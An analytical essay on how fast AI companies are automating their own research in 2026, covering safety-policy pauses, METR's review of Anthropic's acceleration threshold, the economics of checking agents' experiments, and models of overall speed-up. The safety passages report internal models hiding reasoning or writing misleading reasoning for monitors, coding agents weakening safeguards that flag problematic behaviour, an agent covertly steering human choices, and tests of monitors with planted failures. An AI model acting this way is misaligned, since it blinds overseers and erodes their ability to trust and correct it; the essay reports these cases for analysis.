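The interruptions of 2026 are the best evidence that safety rules can slow AI companies. OpenAI restricted Astra on preliminary evidence, before establishing that the model was Critical, and delayed its largest planned training run. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Constantin reports. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

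Sceptics can point to how often the promises change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic published four more versions by July 8. Two of them revised the automated research threshold, though the company called the first of these revisions mostly a clarification.

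A written safeguard can also fail without anyone deciding to waive it. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers weren't running for eleven months, until April 2026, on the platforms where contractors chat with the models to provide feedback. The rule existed during those months, but it didn't protect the contractors' chats or slow them down.

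None of the stops in 2026 came from the automated research threshold. Most followed an incident or a fault that staff had found, and managers decided what to stop and for how long. The Astra restrictions came closest to a rule working as written. The restraints appear to be real, but they depend more on managers' judgment at the time than on the company's earlier promises. Outsiders therefore can't predict from a company's framework how long a new model will be held back.

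### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on a company's own reading of a threshold. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

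The evaluation organisation METR read the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

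A factor of 1.97 is 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. The company could defensibly have described it as either "below two" or "about two", and it had an interest in which description it chose.

Three months later, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company already has. She cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation is probably the main reason the faster pace continues. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

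Her reading is reasonable, but others are possible. The policy's baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, which may differ from the pace of a single earlier year. Anthropic must also expect the trend to accelerate further.

Even if Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed in August, it might not have had to delay anything. It would have had to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that every competitor near that level had contained the risk. The declaration would definitely have led to a full outside review if the public report left out important information.

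METR's work came close to such a review but also showed its limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less access for their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. Readers of either review learn the evaluators' conclusions but have to trust METR on much of the evidence about acceleration.

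### Staff who doubt that the strongest models are safe

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

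OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. Unlike the possible release slowdowns OpenAI described, that delay affected research directly.

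The difference matters because staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so would lose revenue, but it could run more research agents on the chips that would have served customers. A safety rule that blocked only a model's release could therefore speed up the automation of research. It would also leave outsiders with less information, because California doesn't require a company to publish a report on a new model until the company releases it.

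## Why researchers do not leave costly experiments to agents

Even after a company approves a new model for internal use and gives its agents cluster access and chips, its researchers may trust them only with small jobs. Senior staff approve the most expensive training runs, but for other experiments, the person responsible usually decides how much of the work to hand to agents and how carefully to check it before the experiment starts.

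### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has prepared an experiment, and a researcher is deciding whether to read its code and settings before starting. Let p be the chance that the work contains a serious fault, d the share of such faults that the check would catch, and L the loss if nobody catches one. On average the check saves p × d × L, so it is worth making when its cost, c, is lower than that:

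c < p × d × L

A check that takes two working days at $250 an hour costs $4,000. If the chance of a fault is 5% and the check catches half of all faults, it pays for itself only when the possible loss is above $4,000 / (0.05 × 0.5) = $160,000.

The table applies the same 5% and 50% to experiments of three sizes. It counts only wasted chip time, at $2 per chip-hour.

| Experiment | Loss if a fault ruins it | Most that a check is worth |
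|---|---|---|
| 100 chips for two days | $9,600 | $240 |
| 1,000 chips for 80 hours | $160,000 | $4,000 |
| 10,000 chips for 13 weeks | About $44 million | About $1.1 million |

The researcher should spend about an hour on the check for the smallest experiment and then let the agent go ahead, but a check on the largest would be worthwhile even if it took one person two years of work. Researchers who reason this way hand over small experiments first and large training runs last, even if the agent is equally reliable on both.

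The wasted chip time may be the smaller part of the loss. If a $9,600 experiment wrongly suggests that a new data mix works, and the company uses it in a major training run, L is closer to the cost of that run. A larger trial before that run would catch many such mistakes, but it would also take chip time.

Errors also spread when later work builds on earlier work. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because, according to The Rundown AI, a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Similarly, if a hundred agents reuse one faulty line of code, the company suffers a hundred small losses at once, so a spending cap on each experiment protects it less than it seems to.

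The cost of a check includes any delay it causes. If 1,000 chips sit idle for 14 hours until a researcher arrives in the morning, the company loses $28,000, seven times the $4,000 it pays for the check itself. It can avoid most of that loss by running another job on the chips in the meantime.

Researchers have more reason to use an agent during an outage, when delays do more harm. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. This work would normally have taken two to three days.

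Better agents make checks less worthwhile because they lower p, the chance of a fault. If p falls from 5% to 1%, a $4,000 check is worth its cost only when the fault would cause a loss of more than $800,000. The threshold rises to the same $800,000 if the agents stay the same but the researcher's chance of catching a fault, d, falls from 50% to 10%. A company that sees its researchers checking less therefore can't tell from this alone whether its agents have become more reliable or its researchers have become worse at finding faults.

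### How much of the research agents lead

Two existing scales help measure delegation. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic grades its own research and development on six levels, from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. The table's definitions and figures come from Pistillo and colleagues, except the range for level 3, which is derived from the other figures.

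| Automation level | How people and AI divide the work | Share at Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | People do all or most of it | Under 10% |
| 3, "AI collaborates" | Agents do large parts under close direction; people make the decisions and join the parts together | Between 64% and 74% |
| 4, "AI leads" | Agents do most of a task from a general request; people supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
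| 5 | Agents work with full autonomy | None of the work measured |

The share that Claude led was under 1% in February and grew more than 26-fold in six months. But on most of the work in August, agents did large parts of the job while people still made the decisions. Even at level 4, a person makes the final decision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

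Anthropic relied partly on Claude to produce these ratings. According to The Rundown AI, the index weights each task in proportion to human working time. If a team's work for a week came to 100 hours by this measure, and Claude led one 20-hour task and six one-hour tasks, Claude's share would be 26%, even if people made every decision in the other 74 hours.

An AI model that grades AI work may overrate it. It may also miss what people contributed away from the keyboard, such as a conversation in which a colleague ruled out the obvious approach. A constant bias would inflate both the February figure and the 26%, so it would distort the growth between them less than the 26% itself. If Anthropic changed the grading model during those months, the growth is less certain too.

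Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations monitor these figures.

An index based on working time also provides little information about costly experiments. A large training run may take about as many hours to prepare as a small test, although it uses thousands of times as many chips. Claude could lead a quarter of the hours of work at Anthropic while allocating almost none of the chips. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much experiment compute agents can allocate at their own discretion. That figure would show directly how far researchers trust agents with expensive work.

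### How often agents finish a task alone

OpenAI measures something closer to p. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete the research tasks that staff give them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures by how long a person would need for the task:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
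|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, describing it to an agent takes 10 minutes, and checking the result takes 20. At a 23% success rate, the researcher saves an average of 0.23 × 180 − 30, or about 11 minutes per task, even if failed attempts are worthless. Doubling the success rate to 46% increases the saving almost fivefold, to about 53 minutes.

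This calculation holds only if the 20-minute check reveals the failures. A researcher notices a crash at once and loses little, but if an agent measures the wrong thing and reports a plausible improvement, the researcher may build on the result for weeks. Hidden failures like this are what make a costly experiment risky to delegate, and OpenAI's success rate doesn't show how many of the failures were of this kind.

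Success also varied widely with the type of task. From August 1 to October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of their assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models and serving them to users. These results suggest that an agent could watch an expensive run overnight and wake someone when a measurement looks wrong, while people decide what to run and whether to stop it. A needless shutdown could waste days of training, which is much worse than waking someone for a false alarm.

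#### What people choose to delegate

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so part of the rise may come from better choices. Suppose an agent completes 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the tasks it receives are easy, its overall success rate is 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%. If researchers learn what it is good at and make 72% of its tasks easy, the rate rises to 46%, even though the agent has not improved.

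The bias could also run the other way, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder work, which lowers its success rate and hides some of its improvement. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that the figures don't isolate changes in capability. Grouping tasks by length helps somewhat, since agents improved in both groups, but two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty.

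A company could find out whether agents can be trusted with costly experiments by giving each new model the same set of real tasks. It would have to replace any tasks that leaked into training data, and the set would gradually stop resembling researchers' current work.

#### Benchmarks and daily work

Forecasters often measure AI progress by how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam derives a task length of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate from the best benchmark scores at the start of September. From the internal data, he estimates that agents reach 80% only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI (his central estimate) and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark figure is 133 times the OpenAI estimate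 and 177 times the Google one.

Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that a program can grade, as Naam points out, while a researcher's request may leave half the requirements unstated. His comparison still probably exaggerates the gap, because some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist, and these lower the success rate. If more than a fifth of the longer tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 80% on them.

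Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in its staff's coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the results, counting a task as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. The two companies set different tasks and grade them differently, so we can't tell whose agents are better by comparing 76% with 46%. Both companies report rapid improvement, but a researcher at either one who skipped every check would still accept many bad results.

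#### Complaints from people who want the agents

Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work, and criticised the agents' research judgement, even though they run agents constantly. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at the daily peak, on average.

In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents. Researchers might give up less in a real budget decision, but those who disliked working with agents would be unlikely to offer that much. They seem to want agents for much of their work but distrust them with certain parts of it.

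### Judging what to try next

The value of extra experiments depends on choosing good ones, and researchers expected that choice to be hard to automate. The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and worried about AI's reasoning, originality and reliability.

Anthropic tested its models' judgement on real research decisions. It searched staff coding sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 cases in which a researcher investigating an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing, went in an unhelpful direction before recovering. It showed each model only the work up to that detour and asked for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's next step was better.

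Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen a poor next step and compared that choice with its models' suggestions. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, suggestions from Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

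A simple calculation combines the results. Suppose a share q of all decisions are like the detours and the rest are like the strong moments. The model would win

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the time, which passes 50% only if q is above about 68%. An agent with these win rates would therefore outdo a researcher overall only if the researcher went astray in more than two thirds of decisions. Most decisions probably lie between the two groups, and Anthropic picked both groups from its own staff's work, so this is only a rough guide. Newer models may also do better than those of April.

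These results support using an agent as an adviser. A researcher about to follow a false trail has much to gain from a second suggestion and can ignore it when it seems worse. If the agent makes the decision instead, the company loses out in cases where the researcher would have been right. But an adviser helps only if the researcher can recognise the better suggestion, and in these 129 detours nobody recognised it at the time.

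Tests with fixed answers have given mixed results. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck can shift a score by about 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Astra scored below 50%, and two other new models scored close to 50%.

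There are too few pairs for Astra's slightly below-chance score to show that it prefers bad ideas. More importantly, models that are far better than their predecessors at coding and mathematics showed no clear gain here. One reason may be that agents can practise coding on millions of problems with automatic tests, while nobody can quickly tell which of two research proposals would have worked out better. The human score of 77% also suggests that experts often disagree, so the labels are an imperfect guide to which proposal is better.

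A larger comparison of 14 models looks more favourable. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models on forks in long projects, where work could continue in one of two ways. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7%, almost the same as the best score on TASTE. But this benchmark shows each pair twice, in both orders, and counts an answer only if the model picks the better option both times. Random guessing would score 25% (0.5 × 0.5), so 59.7% is far above chance.

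The two tests also cover different decisions. A choice between two next steps in a project comes with a record of what the agent has already tried, and results may soon show whether the choice was right. A research proposal comes with much less evidence. Researchers may therefore trust agents to choose the next step of an experiment well before they let them choose which experiments to run.

OpenAI's interviews suggest that the human lead in ideas is shrinking. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people with all the ideas that OpenAI asked about. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. But contributing a good idea doesn't show that an agent could have picked it out of a hundred, and people still made the selection.

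### Doubt or habit

Much of the reluctance looks justified so far, since agents fail three quarters of the time on some kinds of task. The checking formula can help show when it is only habit. Spending $4,000 to check a $9,600 experiment saves money on average only if p × d, the chance that the experiment is faulty and the check catches the fault, is at least 4,000 / 9,600, or about 42%. If the check catches half of all faults, about 83% of the agent's experiments would have to be faulty. Spending that much to check work at which the agent nearly always succeeds is habit, unless a mistake could do damage beyond the experiment.

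OpenAI reported on October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A researcher who considers only whether the experiment worked would miss this kind of fault, and the damage it causes might depend little on how many chips the experiment used.

#### Why trust is slow to reach large runs

Trust usually comes from a track record, and the most expensive experiments are too rare to provide one. Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure that its agents ruin fewer than 1% of experiments. It would need about 299 experiments in a row without a ruined one, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. That takes two months at five small experiments a day, but 75 years at four major training runs a year.

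The company can only infer from small experiments how agents would manage large ones. The inference is weak where large runs have problems that small ones don't, such as machines that fail several weeks into training. The record also becomes less informative with each new model, because it describes how an earlier model performed. A company that releases a new internal model every two months would barely finish the 299 small experiments before it had to start again.

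Better agents won't remove this friction by themselves, because even a perfect agent would need time to build a track record. Companies can shorten that time by having agents repeat past experiments with known results, or by having an agent record the decisions it would make during a large run while people make the real ones. After the run, the company can compare the two sets of decisions without having risked any compute on the agent's choices.

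Researchers' incentives may also slow automation. A researcher who leaves a large run to an agent has to explain what happened if it fails, while nobody is likely to notice the two days saved if it goes well. The researcher therefore has good personal reasons to check again, even if handing over the run would be best for the company on average. A team leader could change this by accepting part of the blame in advance, for example by setting a cost limit below which staff may let agents run experiments without a detailed check.

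#### What idle agents reveal

Wilmers and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Claude sessions were idle 80% of the time. This does not prove that people hold agents back out of habit, because the same figure can arise when a researcher is never idle and never delays anything on purpose. If a researcher runs five sessions and attends to one at a time, and each agent works only while the others wait for the researcher, every session is idle 80% of the time.

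If agents wait because researchers' attention is limited, the remedy is to make each decision quicker or let agents go further before they ask. If they wait because researchers distrust them, the company needs better evidence of what the agents can safely do. The 80% figure fits both explanations.

The length of time agents work without stopping is firmer evidence of habit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that uninterrupted work in the longest-running Claude Code sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases. If ability had been the only constraint, each new model should have brought a jump. Anthropic concludes that existing models "are capable of more autonomy than they exercise in practice".

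The study also found that experienced users more often let Claude act without approving each step. The habit of approving may simply fade, or users may sensibly extend trust as they see good results. The difference matters little to a company in a hurry, because its agents do less than they could in either case. The data cover Claude Code users in general, most of whom don't risk losing a million-dollar experiment.

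Expertise seems to help people delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a user knew about the field, the more work Claude did per instruction. This fits the checking formula, since an expert can describe a task more precisely and find faults faster. If the best researchers also get the most from agents, the people a company most trusts with a large run are also the best placed to delegate parts of it.

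### When the person's choice adds little

Keeping a decision in human hands may not provide the protection that all of this assumes. In a trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues (2026), people working with an agent that covertly favoured one option chose that option 86% of the time.

Some of these people might have picked the same option anyway, so the agent's influence was probably smaller than 86% suggests. But if researchers accepted 86% of an agent's faulty proposals, their checks would stop only 14% of them. With a 5% chance of a fault, a $4,000 check would then be worth its cost only if the fault would lose the company more than about $570,000, instead of $160,000. A researcher who has worked on a training system for years should be harder to sway. The risk of being misled is greatest when the agent has gathered the evidence, run the comparison and written the summary, because the researcher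 then sees only what the agent chose to include.

People often trust AI with important tasks. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes an analysis of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, more than half of which involved someone delegating a consequential task. Researchers may therefore be cautious about large training runs more because the price of the chips is visible than because they distrust AI in general. They could be much less careful with a cheap experiment whose result will shape an expensive run.

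A company can measure how much protection its people provide. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit for human decision and counting how many of the planted proposals people reject. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. The share rejected would be a direct estimate of d. If people rejected most of the planted proposals, researchers would have good reason to keep the decision. If they rejected few, human review would be causing delay while adding little safety, and the company would need a better check before it could safely remove the old one.

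AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors this way. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in records of agents' work to see what the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI missed. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic wrote that it had not evaluated its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

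## How much the frictions slow research overall

One way to estimate how much the frictions slow a company's research overall is to compare how much more work its staff and agents do with how much faster its models improve. If work has grown much more than the pace of improvement, friction may explain part of the difference. Adding up the separate delays would not show the overall slowdown, because waits overlap and researchers can work on other projects while they wait.

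### Work and progress at Anthropic

Anthropic is the easiest company to examine this way, although the available figures cover different periods:

| Measure | Period | Compared with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8-fold |
| Code contributed per engineer per day | Third quarter of 2026 | 2024 | More than 45-fold |
| Staff estimates of their own output | March 2026 | Working without AI | About 4-fold |
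| Speed of model improvement, estimated by METR | October 2025 to October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2-fold |

The two code figures probably measure different things. The 8-fold figure, from Anthropic's June essay, counts merged lines. The 45-fold figure refers to code "contributed" and comes from the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, as reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) gives quarterly figures for merged code: 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. At the same average growth rate, merged code would have reached about 14 times the old level in the third quarter. New models may have caused a much larger jump, but contributed code may also include scripts and experiments that are never merged.

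Some of the extra code does little for AI research because it improves products for customers without making the next model more capable. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's customer-facing software a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

The 4-fold figure is the median answer in a poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. This excludes extra work that people took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

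There are good reasons to discount such answers. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also gave little weight to an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

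People may also mean different things by "four times the output". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and rates a gain that large as very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models.

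### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The estimate of a doubling comes from the most detailed outside study so far of how AI affects an AI company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

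METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff on the project shared the main judgement.

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

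The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations: the usual method may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Data from unreleased models matter too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could support a different story, in which Mythos brought a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI.)

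#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed to the first rise in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life".

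AI progress has sped up this much before without automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so this earlier speedup can't account for much of the doubling METR found. But it shows that a new training method can also nearly double the pace of progress.

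#### What METR found about bottlenecks

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and work on capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

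Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz writes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

METR's conclusion is consistent with large frictions. Suppose queues and approvals always reduce a company's research speed by a third. If its potential speed rises from three times the old pace to six, its actual speed rises from two times to four. Both double, so progress accelerates just as strongly as it would without the friction. METR's conclusion is therefore evidence against frictions that grow until they cancel further gains from AI, but not against frictions that take a constant share of those gains.

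Bot Mutiny notes that METR's public report has no separate acceleration figures for the stages of training. Without these, readers can't tell whether gains in one stage disappear in the next, which they need to know to locate a bottleneck.

### Running Amdahl's law backwards

Amdahl's law normally predicts the overall speed-up S from the share p of the work that a tool speeds up and the factor s by which it does so. With estimates of S and s, we can solve for p instead:

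p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s)

If agents make part of the work 8 times faster and the whole becomes twice as fast, then that part's share of the original time, p, is 0.5 / 0.875, or about 57%. If the part becomes only 4 times faster and the whole still becomes twice as fast, p is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 67%. The table also shows METR's wider range for the overall speed-up and the 45-fold figure for code.

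| Overall speed-up | Share sped up, if 4 times faster | If 8 times faster | If 45 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 31% | 26% | 24% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 76% | 68% |

The result depends more on how fast the models improve than on how fast agents write code. If overall progress has doubled, going from an 8-fold to a 45-fold increase in code lowers the share by only 6 percentage points, while varying overall progress from 1.3-fold to 3-fold changes the share by about 50 points.

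In the central case, a project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50, and 43 of those hours go to work that AI has not sped up. Those 43 hours should not be treated as the time lost to reviewers, permissions and queues.

One reason is that lines of code overstate how much faster people work. If the real gain were 3-fold instead of 8-fold, the share of work sped up would be 75%. If it were 2-fold, the share would be 100%, and there would be no gap for friction to explain.

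Limits on what agents can do also leave some work to people. People still spend time choosing research directions because agents are poor at some of those decisions, and a company can't save that time by changing its rules. Agents fail at many of the longer tasks researchers give them, so people have to finish or redo the work.

More basically, the formula describes how long it takes to finish a fixed amount of work, but AI progress is open-ended. Better models also depend on computing power, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. A company with no internal friction could therefore do eight times as much work but improve its models only twice as fast.

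The figure for faster work already reflects some friction. The 8-fold rise counts only merged code, so it excludes changes that reviewers rejected or haven't yet reached. Staff who estimated their output in March may also have allowed for time spent waiting. Faster review could therefore raise both s and S, so the gap between them is neither an upper nor a lower limit on friction.

### What eight times as much code implies

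Kwa tries to work out from the same 8-fold figure how much more research each person at Anthropic produces. He assumes that research needs both code and other work, such as planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. In his simplest model, research output Y is

Y = N^β × O^(1−β)

where N is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is a half and AI speeds up only the coding, eight times as much code raises each researcher's output by √8, or about 2.83 times.

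This model assumes that code can partly replace other work. A researcher might test five ideas instead of thinking carefully about which one to test, for example. Kwa also tries other assumptions about how easily the two kinds of work replace each other:

| How well code replaces other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
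| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| Well (elasticity 3) | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

The gain depends little on how well code can replace other work, because the 8-fold rise in code is fixed. If code is a poor substitute, researchers write eight times as much only if coding has become extremely fast, which also frees plenty of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code.

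Kwa's model also rules out an extreme bottleneck, in which each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work that AI can't speed up. Suppose coding used to take half of everyone's time and then became instant. Researchers could spend twice as long on the other work, so they could use at most twice as much code, but Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much.

That is some evidence that review, approvals and similar work don't strictly limit what the company can do with more code. But this inference assumes that researchers write code only when it helps their research. If they write it because it is easy or enjoyable, the amount of merged code can keep growing while the important work waits for a decision or for chips.

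#### Why the true gain may be smaller

Kwa examines three ways his estimate could be too high. AI may use more lines to do the same job, researchers may write code of little use, and they may spend too much time coding. For example, METR staff have used AI to build a program they would not have written by hand, which maps all the tasks in a project and how they depend on one another.

A second version of the model assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, which lowers the estimated gain to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa then adjusts for AI making code longer. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers added roughly 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, which implies a gain in research output of about 1.84 to 2.08.

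Longer code and useless code together could shrink the gain much more. If half of that 4.4-fold amount also had no research value, the simple model would give a gain of √2.2, or about 1.5-fold. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate because code output kept rising quickly even after AI was writing most of it. He notes that others at METR disagree.

A 2.83-fold gain per researcher still wouldn't make the company's research 2.83 times faster, because researchers share a limited supply of chips. Kwa uses the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's version of the earlier formula for labour (L) and computing power (C), in which the pace of research is proportional to

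L^0.55 × C^0.45

With no extra chips, 2.83 times the labour gives 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77 times the pace of research. Doubling the pace would take 3.52 times the labour. Under this formula, an 8-fold rise in code therefore less than doubles the pace of research, even if no rules or queues slow the work.

### Why models improve more slowly than researchers work

Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's doubling and working out how much labour it would require. She treats a model's capabilities as the product of training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units a year to four while compute still adds one, better methods must add three. Cotra considers a range of 2 to 3 times faster progress in methods, since METR's estimate and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

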